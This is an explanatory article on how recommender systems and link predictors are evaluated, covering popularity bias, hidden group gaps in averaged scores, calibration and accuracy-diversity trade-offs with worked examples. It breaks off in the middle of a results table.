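# Accuracy, diversity and popularity bias in recommender systems, and what they show about average benchmark scores for AI models

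## What recommenders and link predictors do, and how they are scored

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a large catalogue. Netflix uses one to suggest films, and Amazon uses one to suggest books. A link predictor scores pairs of nodes in a network, such as people or proteins, by how likely they are to be connected. Researchers usually rank methods of either kind by an aggregate score, which averages a method's results over all test cases. Since at least 2006, critics have argued that this practice favours methods that push popular items and serve some users badly. Developers of face recognisers, medical classifiers and language models also compare their systems by average scores, so a similar criticism may apply to those comparisons.

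### From a table of ratings to a network

A recommender starts with a table that has one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds a rating, or just a mark that the user bought, watched or saved the item. Nearly all the cells are empty. The table that Netflix released for a public contest in 2006 covered 480,189 customers and 17,770 titles, and its little over 100 million ratings filled about 1.2% of the cells (Sill, 2010, *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*). The recommender has to guess which empty cells stand for items a user would like.

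Most methods do this by collaborative filtering, which uses other users' behaviour and needs no information about a film's content. A nearest-neighbour method looks for people whose ratings rise and fall with Ann's, or for films whose ratings rise and fall with those of the films she liked. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. If Ann's numbers are (2, 1) and a film's are (1, 3), the predicted score is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. Training adjusts all the numbers until these sums come close to the known ratings, and the same calculation then predicts the missing ones. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, though Sill reports one that had *American Pie* at the top and *Citizen Kane* at the bottom.

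The same table can be drawn as a network, with a node for each user and each item and a line wherever a cell is filled. The number of lines at a node is its degree, so an item's degree is the number of users who chose it. Recommending then means guessing which missing lines belong in the network. *Determinable and interpretable network representation for link prediction* (2022) describes recommendation as link prediction in a network with two kinds of node.

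*Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (Lü and Zhou, 2010) sets out the general task, with biology as its motivating case. It reports that 80% of the molecular interactions in yeast cells and 99.7% of those in human cells were still unknown. Laboratory tests are expensive, so a decent ranking of candidate pairs saves a lot of money. The simplest link predictor counts the neighbours that two nodes share. A user and an item never share one, because every link runs from a user to an item. The nearest equivalent, which is collaborative filtering in network terms, is a three-step route from Ann to a film she liked, then to another viewer of that film, and then to something else that viewer liked.

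### Hiding part of the record

Companies can test a recommender on live customers, and researchers can recruit volunteers to try it. Most academics instead use offline evaluation, in which they hide some past records from the system and use those records to score it. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published studies used this method. It costs little, and other groups can repeat it on the same data.

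The experimenter removes some of the filled cells and trains the system on the rest. In *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, for example, Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008) removed 10% of the links at random. For each user, the system then ranks the items that the user has no remaining link to. The experimenter counts how many of the user's removed items appear in the top k places (the hits) and averages the count over users.

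One important decision in this test is which cells to hide. In *Evaluating Recommendation Systems*, Shani and Gunawardana say the test should ideally replay the record in chronological order, since a real system can't learn from future choices. Hiding cells at random takes less computation.

The scoring can also count a good recommendation as a miss. If the system puts a film in Ann's top ten and her record doesn't include it, the experimenter marks it wrong. Shani and Gunawardana point out that she may never have heard of the film and would have been glad of the suggestion. The gaps in her record are also missing not at random, which means that whether a preference was recorded depends on what the preference was or on what the site had shown her.

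Scores also depend on which items compete for the top places. In *What recommenders recommend*, Jannach, Lerche and colleagues ran the same algorithms on about 400,000 film ratings under two rules. When each user's list could include only films with a rating in that user's hidden data, liked films filled 41.6% of the top ten places for Funk-SVD, a matrix factorisation method, and 36.1% for BPR, a method that learns to rank rather than to predict stars. When the whole catalogue competed, the figures dropped to 5.6% for Funk-SVD and 10.9% for BPR, which put BPR ahead.

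### Four scores for one list

Suppose the system has ten films left to rank for Ann, including three that the experimenter removed from her record. The system ranks those three first, third and eighth, and shows her the top five.

Precision at k is the share of the k items shown that are hits. Ann's list has two hits in five places, so precision at 5 is 0.40. Recall at k is the share of the hidden items that appear in the top k. Ann's list includes two of the three hidden items, so recall at 5 is 0.67. A longer list tends to raise recall and lower precision.

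Neither number changes if the two hits move to other places in the five. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more weight to relevant items near the top. A hit in place i scores 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Ann's list scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A perfect list would have the three hidden films in the first three places and score 2.13. Ann's NDCG is therefore 1.5/2.13, or 0.70.

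AUC takes in the whole ranking, not just the top five. It is the chance that a method scores a randomly drawn true case above a randomly drawn false one. With three hidden films and seven others, there are 21 pairs. The hidden film in first place ranks above all seven others, the one in third above six, and the one in eighth above two, so AUC is 15/21, or 0.71. In Lü and Zhou's formula, a tie counts as half. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

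The table compares Ann's list with a worse one, in which the hidden films come fourth, fifth and eighth.

| Score | Hidden films in places 1, 3 and 8 | Hidden films in places 4, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| NDCG at 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.48 |

AUC can be high on a large catalogue even when the list shown to the user is useless. If a recommender ranks 10,000 films and puts Ann's one hidden film 100th, AUC is 0.99 but precision at 10 is zero.

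Precision, recall and NDCG also give the same score, zero, to a film Ann hated and a film she never came across. This matters once users can say what they dislike. In *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Kim, Hwang and Park (2026) tested six recommenders designed to learn from dislikes. On data from the review site Epinions, SIGformer had the highest NDCG but placed a liked item above a disliked one only 45.8% of the time, which was the lowest rate of the six and below the 50% expected by chance. On KuaiRec, a set of video-viewing records, however, SIGformer again had the highest NDCG and ordered 89% of such pairs correctly, though with a different setting for how it used the dislikes.

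Average error depends on whether it is taken over ratings, items or users. Shani and Gunawardana note that when a few items supply most of the test ratings, the average over ratings is largely the error on those items. If every item should count equally, they suggest computing the error for each item first and then averaging the results.

The same scores have been used for several generations of algorithms. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) applies precision, recall and NDCG to top-ten lists from ChatGPT, and also measures how varied and how unfamiliar the recommendations are.

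### The long tail, and measures of variety

In any large catalogue, a few items have far more users than the rest. The many items with few interactions each are called the long tail. How steeply the number of users drops from the most popular items to the tail varies by the kind of catalogue. In the Netflix sample that Zhou and colleagues used, the twenty most popular films each had, on average, 31.7% of all users. The figure was 7.2% for the music site RateYourMusic and 5.6% for the web-bookmarking site Delicious.

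Uneven popularity is not suspicious in itself. Some films appeal to more people than others, and some products are better or cheaper, as *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) notes. The survey found "popularity bias" used in more than one sense. In the stricter sense, it is a system's tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Other authors apply the term to any emphasis on popular items, which would count a bestseller list as biased even when its readers want bestsellers.

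Individual diversity measures how varied the items in one user's list are. It is usually the average dissimilarity between all pairs of items in the list. For example, if a list has two westerns and a musical, and items differ only when their genres do, two of the three pairs differ, so the diversity is 0.67.

Aggregate diversity is how much of the catalogue is recommended across all users. It can vary independently of individual diversity. If a million people are all recommended the same ten films from ten genres, each list is varied, but the rest of the catalogue is never recommended. The simplest measure is coverage, which *Inferring users' preferences through leveraging their social relationships* (2017) defines as the number of distinct items in all the lists divided by the number of items in the system. Zhou and colleagues instead compare users' lists in pairs. If two lists of 20 items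 share five, the distance between them is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

Coverage counts an item recommended once the same as one recommended a million times, so researchers often add the Gini index, a measure of inequality. To calculate it, they sort the n items by increasing share of all recommendations, multiply the j-th item's share by (2j − n − 1), add up the products and divide by n − 1. Four items with shares of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% give (−0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.8)/3 = 0.53. If all shares are equal, the index is 0, and if one item gets all the recommendations, it is 1. The direction differs between papers, and in *A Network Resource Allocation Recommendation Method with An Improved Similarity Measure* (2023) a higher value means a more even spread.

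Results from Jannach and colleagues show the difference between coverage and concentration. On a catalogue of 963 films, Funk-SVD recommended 860 to at least one user, but 100 films made up 88% of its recommendations. Another matrix factorisation method recommended only about 40 films in total. The two methods' average errors in predicting star ratings were 0.847 and 0.861, so close that few people would choose between them on accuracy.

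Novelty is how unlikely the user is to know the item already. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by self-information, log₂(number of users / item's degree). Among 1,024 users, a film that 512 of them have seen carries log₂(2) = 1 bit, and a film that four have seen carries log₂(256) = 8 bits. The estimate is crude because an enthusiast may know every obscure film in a genre. An unfamiliar film can also be a bad suggestion, so Shani and Gunawardana advise considering novelty together with accuracy.

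### The Netflix Prize and its critics

On 2 October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could beat its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. It scored entries by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. Sill reports that Cinematch scored 0.9513, that the target was 0.8563, and that 5,169 teams competed. After three years two teams finished with the same score. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 24 minutes earlier, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009).

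The contest judged entries only on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues complained that it did not measure novelty or how personal the results were. A post on the Communications of the ACM website, written during the contest, raised the more basic problem that RMSE penalises an error on a film you would never watch as heavily as an error on one you would love, even though a person who wants ten good suggestions cares only about the second.

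The best-known objection came in April 2006, before the prize, in McNee, Riedl and Konstan's *Being accurate is not enough*. They wrote that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been "misguided" and even detrimental, since the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. They called their arguments informal, and the paper does not measure the problem. In 2012, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, including researchers from Netflix and LinkedIn, opened a workshop by reporting a general consensus that measuring error in predicted ratings was far from enough.

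Netflix never put the winning blend of models into production, though it did use two simpler algorithms from the contest. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The main reasons were that effort and changes in Netflix's business in the meantime, although people sometimes tell the story as a vindication of the critics.

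Researchers concluded from these years that safe, popular suggestions score well and obscure ones score badly, so adding variety reduces accuracy. Shani and Gunawardana treat this loss of accuracy as the most obvious trade-off in the field. Zhou and colleagues put the word "apparent" in their title because a hybrid of two algorithms had improved both accuracy and diversity. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, observe that NDCG, precision and recall have since replaced RMSE, but researchers still optimise against old records. They cite a review of papers on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of the papers used a single metric.

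### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The complaint against averages contains three separate claims. A town's buses are enough to pull them apart.

An operator runs 900 day trips a month, 95% of them on time, and 100 night trips, 50% of them on time. Its overall punctuality is 90.5%, but a passenger can't tell from that figure how punctual the night trips are. This is a **hidden gap**, a difference in performance between groups that the overall score does not show.

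A rival bidding for the same contract would manage 90% by day and 80% by night, or 89% overall. The council ranks the bids by the overall figure, so the first operator wins, although night passengers would be much better off with the rival. This is a **rank reversal**, in which the method that wins on the aggregate score loses on a particular group or on better test data.

The council now pays the winner a bonus for overall punctuality, so the winner moves its spare drivers from the night routes to the day routes. Punctuality rises to 97% on day trips and falls to 40% on night trips, and the overall figure improves to 91.3%. This is a **selection effect**, in which choosing or training systems by their aggregate score makes them worse for some group than they would otherwise be.

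A hidden gap does not imply a rank reversal. If every bidder manages only 50% at night, or if the best bidder overall also runs the best night service, the council's ranking is right for everyone. Finding a reversal requires scoring at least two systems on the neglected group.

A rank reversal is also not enough to show a selection effect. It shows that night passengers would prefer the rival, but whether the council's rule harmed them depends on whether the council actually followed it and what would have happened otherwise. If the council would otherwise have kept an old operator that ran 30% of its night trips on time, ranking by the average improved night service, though by less than choosing the rival would have. A selection effect can also occur without a rank reversal. If all the bidders have spent years trying to raise their averages, one may be the best both by day and by night and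 still run a worse night service than the town would have had under another rule. A comparison in which only the target changes would settle whether there is a selection effect.

Two experiments by Jannach and colleagues suggest how the choice of metric can affect what a system recommends. In the first, they removed every film with fewer than 200 ratings from Funk-SVD's recommendations. Precision measured against the whole catalogue doubled, from 0.057 to 0.114, while precision among films the user had rated fell from 0.415 to 0.384. A developer who tracked only the first measure would have good reason to drop the obscure films, though the experiment does not show that any developer has done so. In the second, they varied the length of training. RMSE was best after about 50 rounds, but the Gini index kept falling until about 120, so stopping at the best RMSE concentrates recommendations on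 fewer films than training longer does. This puts the omitted films at a disadvantage, but because the test involved no live users, it did not measure what any group of viewers lost.

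## Why an average can favour popular items and large groups: the mathematical models

In the bus example, the council picked the bid with the worse night service because night trips made up only a tenth of the total. The same arithmetic applies to any score averaged over groups of unequal size. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's test cases come from a majority group and 10% from a minority. Model A gets 92% of the majority's cases right and 50% of the minority's. Model B gets 88% and 80% right, respectively.

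- Model A: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 50 = 87.8
- Model B: 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 = 87.2

Model A wins, although it is wrong about half of the minority's cases.

Switching from B to A raises the average only if the minority's share, w, is below about 11.8%. The majority gains 4 points and the minority loses 30, so the average rises when 4(1 − w) > 30w, or w < 4/34. More generally, if the majority gains G points and the minority loses L, the average rises whenever w < G/(G + L). With a minority of 10%, a developer can take almost nine points from the minority for every point the majority gains and still move up the ranking. With a minority of 1%, the developer can take almost 99.

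A may still be the right choice. Out of 1,000 people, A is right for 878 and B for 872, so anyone who thinks all errors matter equally should prefer A. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) instead treats accuracy as a resource to share out and follows the philosopher John Rawls in putting the worst-off group first. That would favour B, which is right for 80% of that group, compared with 50% for A. B also wins if the two groups count equally, by 84% to 71%. Which rule is right depends on how much an error harms the people in each group, which these figures don't measure.

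The benchmark's weights can also fail to match each group's share of users. If the minority makes up 10% of the test cases but 20% of the eventual users, A still wins the benchmark, but in use A would be right 83.6% of the time and B 86.4%. Even someone who cares only about overall accuracy should then prefer B.

### Training for the average

Developers use average error both to train models and to rank them, which is how a selection effect could arise. Hashimoto and colleagues write the average error as α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …, where α is a group's share of the data and R is that group's average error, so a group with a small α has little influence on the trained model.

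In the simplest example, a system has to give everyone the same number. One group wants 1 and the other wants −1, and the error is the squared distance from what the user wanted. If the groups are the same size, the best answer, meaning the one with the lowest average error, is 0, which is equally bad for both. If 90% of users want 1, the best answer is the mean, 0.8. The majority's error is then 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24. If the error is the plain distance rather than its square, the best answer is exactly 1, and the minority has no influence on it.

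The conflict exists only because everyone gets the same answer. A system that could tell the groups apart would give one group the answer 1 and the other −1. Recommenders can often do something like this because they have a record of each user's past choices.

Even when one model could serve both groups well, training may take a long time to produce it. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a model's error through many small adjustments. They prove that when the minority is small enough, the best model for all the data is very close to a "stereotypical" model that fits the majority alone. Training tends to move towards the stereotypical model and then progress slowly, because the minority's cases contribute little to each adjustment.

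In one experiment, they trained a neural network first on only the majority's images and then on the full data, of which the minority made up about 3%. The second stage took 469 passes through the data on average, even though it changed the network's weights by only 0.6% of their overall size. Ordinary training runs last a few hundred passes, so a developer who stops when the average error levels off could end up with the stereotypical model. But the experiment deliberately started from that model, so it does not show how often ordinary training gets stuck there.

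Hashimoto and colleagues add a feedback loop, in which users who get bad results leave and the developer retrains the model on those who stay. In their simulation, two groups start with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Chance makes one group slightly smaller, so the next model fits it slightly worse and more of its members leave. After 500 rounds, almost none of that group are left. Whether this happens in a real product depends on how strongly errors drive people away, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. To prevent it, they give extra weight during training to the cases with the largest errors, which protects a badly served group even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

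### Exposure decides what the test can count

For a recommender, the weights come partly from what people have had a chance to see. Suppose 20% of users would like a popular film, and half of all users have seen it and left a record. Then 10% of users (0.2 × 0.5) have a recorded like for it. A niche film would please 30% of users, but only a tenth of those users have left a record, so just 3% of all users have a recorded like for it. A tester who hides some of these records and counts hits will rate the popular film more than three times as highly, even though the niche film would please 1.5 times as many users.

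The test ranks the two films wrongly because the popular film has five times the niche film's exposure, while the niche film has only 1.5 times the popular film's appeal. In this example, exposure causes the data to be missing not at random, but taste can also cause this. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) found a significant positive association between a film's rating and people's tendency to select it.

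Counting recorded dislikes instead of likes reverses the bias. In the example, 40% of users have a recorded dislike for the popular film (0.8 × 0.5) and 7% for the niche one (0.7 × 0.1), so the popular film looks far worse. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in general, metrics that count hits favour popular recommendations, while metrics that count recorded mistakes penalise them.

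Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, show how large the distortion can be. They built a complete, partly synthetic table of film ratings so that they could calculate every method's true error. They then revealed about 5% of the table, keeping the original data's mix of star ratings, in which low ratings are scarce. They scored two deliberately flawed sets of predictions, one that gave five stars to some films that deserved one star and another that gave five stars to an equal number of films that deserved four.

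| Average error, in stars | Five stars for one-star films | Five stars for four-star films |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Revealed ratings only | 0.011 | 0.173 |

The predictions with much worse mistakes scored better on the revealed ratings, because so few of those ratings were one-star that the test missed most of the mistakes.

A tester who knows how likely each rating was to enter the record can correct for this by dividing by that probability, a method called inverse propensity scoring. For the two films above, 0.10/0.5 = 0.20 and 0.03/0.1 = 0.30, which are the true shares of users who would like them. Schnabel and colleagues recovered the true errors, 0.102 and 0.026, in the same way. They knew the probabilities because they had set them, but with ordinary data the tester has to estimate them. The method can't help with an item that had no chance of entering the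 record. It is also unstable for rarely seen items, because a rating with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing counts a thousand times when it does.

### When popularity is a good guide

Many items are popular because many people like them, and recommending those items is reasonable. In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) worked out when recommending popular items is reasonable. They compare two ways of making a single list for everybody. One ranks items by the number of recorded likes, and the other by average rating, which here means the share of an item's records that are likes. For each list, they consider the chance that a user likes the top item (true precision) and the chance that the user likes it and the test data contain that like (observed precision).

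Suppose the chance of a record depends only on whether the user likes the item. Then both rankings are the best possible for a single list, and the test result matches the truth. For example, if half of all likes are recorded, the popular film gets recorded likes from 10% of users and the niche film from 15%, which is the right order. This holds whether people record their likes more or less often than their dislikes.

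Now suppose the chance of a record depends only on the item, as in the original example. Ranking by average rating gives the right order, because likes are 20% of the popular film's records and 30% of the niche film's. Ranking by number of likes gives the wrong order but scores best on the test. Its true accuracy is close to the best possible if appeal varies much more than exposure from item to item, and close to that of a random ranking if exposure varies much more.

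Real catalogues mix the two cases, so any outcome is possible. Cañamares and Castells averaged over 10,000 random combinations of the probabilities for a catalogue of 3,700 items. Ranking by number of likes appeared optimal in observed precision, but in true precision it was only slightly better than random ranking and worse than ranking by average rating. The calculation gives all combinations equal weight, but there is no reason to think they are equally likely in real markets.

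Cañamares and Castells also collected data to test the theory. About 1,000 people each listened to around 100 tracks chosen at random from the music service Deezer, and said whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. To imitate ordinary data, Cañamares and Castells kept only the answers about tracks a person already knew. Measured on those answers, ranking tracks by their number of likes did far better than random. Measured on all the answers, its top recommendation did slightly but significantly worse than random. Ranking by average rating did better, though not well.

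The researchers then shuffled familiarity among the tracks, so that how well known a track was had no relation to how many people liked it. Ranking tracks by their number of likes now had higher true accuracy than random recommendation, and ranking by average rating did better still. The earlier below-random result therefore came from the mixture of taste and exposure in the real answers, and a different catalogue might not produce it.

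The same problem affected personalised methods. Cañamares and Castells compared two versions of a nearest-neighbour recommender, one that favours items with many likes and one that favours items with high average ratings. The version that favours popular items scored higher on the restricted record but lower on the full answers, a rank reversal. The sample is small and covers only music, but because the tracks were chosen at random, the full answers are a much fairer test than an ordinary log of what people played.

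Popularity is also very easy for a system to learn. Cañamares and Castells show that, on two public sets of film ratings, recommending the same popular films to everyone scored about half as well as personalised methods. A developer can therefore get a good part of the available score without learning anything about individual users. In link prediction, a developer can use a node's degree in the same way.

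### Ten romances for a user who also likes action

The groups in an average can also be one person's different tastes. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) imagines a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. The recommender must pick ten more, and the tester scores it by how well it predicts films held back from the user's history.

If the recommender knows the user's preferences between genres but nothing about individual films, romance is always the best guess, and it is right 70% of the time. Guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

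All ten places can still go to romances when the recommender takes each film's popularity into account. The probability that the user plays a film is the probability of choosing its genre multiplied by the probability of choosing that film within the genre. In a large set of ratings from the film site MovieLens, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. This user is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action. If the top film is equally dominant in both genres, the user is slightly more likely to play the tenth romance than the top action film, so the list contains only romances. A somewhat longer list would include some action films.

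Even with perfect, unbiased data, filling each place in a list with the film the user is most likely to watch can leave out a taste that accounts for 30% of their viewing. Steck points out that, in the same way, the less active people on a shared account can get few recommendations.

Steck's remedy is calibration, which means matching the genres in the list to their shares in the user's history. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over genres of p ln(p/q), where p is the genre's share in the history and q is its share in the list, with 1% of p mixed in to avoid division by zero. If the history is 70% romance and 30% action, a list of seven romances and three action films scores 0, six and four score 0.02, and ten romances score 1.13. The recommender then reorders its suggestions to balance predicted accuracy against calibration.

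Calibration differs from diversity. With only two genres, the most varied list would have five films from each, and with more genres it might include documentaries that this user has never watched. Steck expects calibration to reduce measured accuracy, which raises the question of why anyone should prefer a list with fewer hits.

### When the user will watch only one film

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, argue that people use only a few of the items they see. Someone choosing a film for the evening needs one good suggestion, and a second adds little.

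Their model has m types of item. In any session the user wants exactly one type, which is type t with probability pₜ. A user who wants type t likes the i-th best item of that type with probability qₜ,ᵢ, independently of the others, and likes nothing of any other type. The recommender has to choose how many items of each type, nₜ, to put in a list of n. It could aim for either of two things:

- Accuracy, the expected share of the list that the user likes. To calculate it, add up pₜqₜ,ᵢ for every item in the list and divide by n.
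- Utility, the chance that the user likes at least one item. This is 1 minus the chance that every item fails. For each type, the chance that the user wants it and finds nothing good is pₜ × (1 − qₜ,₁) × (1 − qₜ,₂) × …, up to the last item of that type.

Take Steck's user and suppose that each film of the right genre has a 50% chance of pleasing.

| List of ten | Accuracy | Chance of at least one liked film |
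|---|---|---|
| 10 romance, 0 action | 35% | 69.9% |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 29% | 95.7% |
| 6 romance, 4 action | 27% | 97.0% |

For example, the accuracy for seven romances and three action films is (0.7 × 7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.29.

A list of ten romances has the highest accuracy but leaves the user with nothing to watch on nights when they want an action film. The tenth romance raises the chance that the user finds a film they like by less than 0.1 percentage points, while a first action film would raise it by 15 points.

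Peng and colleagues prove that when every item of the right type is equally likely to please, the most accurate list contains only the most likely type, however long the list is. The list with the highest utility moves towards equal shares of each type as it gets longer, whatever the user's preferences between types. In this example, the greater likelihood of romance justifies only one or two extra romance films, which hardly affect the shares in a list of 100.

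Equal shares differ from the seven romances and three action films that Steck recommends. The seven-three split appears if films of the right genre vary in how good they are, instead of just pleasing or failing. Suppose their values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most are ordinary and a few are much better. If all ten films count, each romance adds 0.7 on average and each action film adds 0.3, so ten romances are best, with a total of 7.0 against 5.8 for seven and three.

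If only the best film counts, the best list of ten is seven romances and three action films, with an expected value of 2.37, compared with 2.05 for ten romances. The expected value of the best of n films in a genre is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so the nth romance adds 0.7/n and the nth action film adds 0.3/n. The seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, more than an eighth romance (0.0875) or a fourth action film (0.075).

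The best split depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how often exceptionally good films turn up.

| Value of a film of the right genre | Best ten if only the top film counts | Romance share in a very long list |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases or fails, 50% each | 6 romance, 4 action | 50% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 6 romance, 4 action | 60% |
| Exponential | 7 romance, 3 action | 70% |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 9 romance, 1 action | 84% |

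When the values of films have an upper limit, a few romances are enough to get close to it, and the remaining places on the list are better given to action films. Under a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, another romance always has a fair chance of being much better than all the others. With an exponent of 1.2, romances make up more than 99% of a very long list. So even a user who watches only one film may be best served by a list with almost no variety.

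The number of films the user watches matters as well, because variety helps most when people use a small part of what they see. Peng and colleagues simulated the pleases-or-fails case for the same 70/30 preferences. The best list of ten had six romances if at most two liked films counted, but was all romances if up to five counted. In the best list of 100, about half the films were romances even when up to ten liked films counted.

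The most accurate list can include more than one type of item. If the recommender runs out of good romances quickly, an action film becomes more likely to please the user than another romance. Peng and colleagues assume that the chance of an item pleasing the user falls with its rank i roughly as 1/i^α. When α = 1, the most accurate long list contains each type in proportion to how likely the user is to enjoy it. When α is above 1, the most accurate list and the most useful one have the same proportions. Peng and colleagues consider values above 1 unrealistic for a well-stocked catalogue.

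When quality does not fall with rank, the most useful list includes more items from types where each item is less likely to please the users who want that type. Peng and colleagues compare this to a supermarket, which sells milk to more customers than ice cream but gives ice cream more shelf space, because one kind of milk suits most people who want milk. Suppose 60% of users want a type whose items each have a 70% chance of pleasing them, and 40% want a type whose items each have a 30% chance. The more popular type should then get only about 23% of a long list.

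Another test used data from the book site Goodreads, with 206 users and a fitted model of taste in place of fixed types. Lists built for accuracy had a higher average match score with books the user later read, while lists built to cover all the user's past interests had a higher best match score. These scores came from the fitted model, so the test does not show which lists would have made readers happier.

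The model simplifies by assuming that users want one type of item at a time, that each item belongs to only one type, and that users find the best item in the list without effort. It also assumes that they don't enjoy variety for its own sake. The model covers only one user, so it doesn't address aggregate diversity.

### Four conditions to check

These models suggest four things to look for before concluding that a higher average comes at some group's expense. Not all four have to be present. Unequal weights and a conflict between the groups were enough in Models A and B, and Steck's example works without any distortion from exposure.

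- **Unequal weights.** The smaller a group's share of the test cases, the more it can lose without lowering the average. Scoring each group separately shows whether this has happened, provided the tester knows who belongs to which group.
- **Test data shaped by exposure.** If people could record opinions only on what they had come across, the test may rank systems wrongly even for someone who cares only about the total. Asking people about randomly chosen items gives a fairer comparison.
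- **A cheap signal that correlates with the test labels.** Popularity is the main example for recommenders. Scoring a method that uses nothing else shows how much of the available score it can earn.
- **A real conflict between groups.** Serving one group better must cost another something, whether because everyone gets the same answer, the list is short or training stops early. If one system has the best score in every group, it also has the best average, whatever the weights.

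## Scoring the same recommenders on less popular items

Popular items dominate an ordinary offline test because they have most of the records. A researcher can check how much this affects the results, without collecting new data, by scoring the same methods again on only the less popular items. When Zhou and colleagues did this with four recommenders, the method that had come last on the ordinary test came first.

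### Two ways to spread a score through a network

Two of the four methods, ProbS and HeatS, start from the films a user has seen. They pass scores through the network to other viewers of those films, and then to the other films those viewers have seen. ProbS splits scores at each step, while HeatS averages them.

Suppose Ann has seen only a western. Ben and Cal have seen the western and a blockbuster, and Dee has seen the western and an obscure documentary. Eve and Fay have seen only the blockbuster.

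ProbS (probabilistic spreading) works like a random walk. The western starts with a score of 1 and splits it equally among its four viewers, who get 0.25 each. Each viewer then splits that score equally among the films they have seen. The blockbuster receives 0.125 each from Ben and Cal, for a total of 0.25. The documentary receives only 0.125, from Dee, so ProbS recommends the blockbuster to Ann.

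HeatS (heat spreading) gives each viewer the average score of the films they have seen, which is 0.5 for Ben, Cal and Dee and 0 for Eve and Fay. Each film then gets the average score of its viewers. The blockbuster's average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 and the documentary's is 0.5, so HeatS recommends the documentary.

HeatS ranks the blockbuster below the documentary because Eve and Fay, who share no films with Ann, lower the blockbuster's average. The documentary's only viewer happens to share a film with Ann. HeatS can therefore put a film at the top of the list because of a single viewer.

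This happened often in the Netflix sample of 10,000 users and 6,000 films. The top 20 films from HeatS had an average self-information of 12.9 bits, the value for a film that only one or two users had seen. The average for ProbS was 1.85 bits, the value for a film that about 2,800 users had seen.

### Hiding only the rarer films

Zhou and colleagues compared ProbS and HeatS with a plain popularity ranking and with user similarity, which recommends films that people with overlapping tastes have seen. Their main accuracy measure was relative rank, which is the hidden film's place in the user's list divided by the list's length. Lower values are better, and random ordering gives about 0.5.

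They first hid 10% of all links at random. In a second test, they hid only links to films with fewer than 100 users, each with a probability of one half. The table also gives precision in the top 20 as a multiple of that of random recommendations.

| Method | Relative rank, random links | Relative rank, rarer films | Precision vs random, random links | Precision vs random, rarer films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
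| Popularity | 0.057 | 0.327 | 58.7 | 0.000 |
| User similarity | 0.051 | 0.308 | 68.5 | 0.000 |
| ProbS | 0.045 | 0.279 | 70.4 | 0.014 |
| HeatS | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.11 | 0.679 |

The ranking reversed, but HeatS won the second test by only a small margin. Its top 20 also contained fewer of the hidden films than a random list would have. Someone who liked rare films would have had little reason to prefer it.

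The second test is also biased. Popular films still take up places in the list, but none of them can count as a hit, because the test hid no links to them. The popularity ranking was therefore bound to score zero in the top 20. A method can do better on this test just by moving popular films down, including films the user would have enjoyed. A control that ranked films from least to most popular would show how much of HeatS's lead came from that, but Zhou and colleagues did not include one. They conclude that the right method depends on the task.

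### Mixing the two methods

To score a film for Ann, who has seen the western, ProbS and HeatS both take the people who have seen both films and add up 1 divided by the number of films each person has seen. The sum is 1 for the blockbuster and 0.5 for the documentary. ProbS then divides the sum by the degree of the western, while HeatS divides it by the degree of the film being scored.

The hybrid divides by a mixture of the two: (degree of the recommended film)^(1−λ) × (degree of the film already seen)^λ. Setting λ to 1 gives ProbS, and setting it to 0 gives HeatS. In Ann's network, the blockbuster scores 0.25 for every λ because it and the western both have four viewers. The documentary scores 0.5/4^λ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.125 as λ rises from 0 to 1. It ties with the blockbuster at λ = 0.5.

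Zhou and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best relative rank on each dataset and compared the result with pure ProbS. Personalisation is the average distance between different users' lists.

| Data | λ | Relative rank | Precision in top 20 | Personalisation | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 0.23 | 10.6% better | +16.5% | +28.5% | +28.8% |
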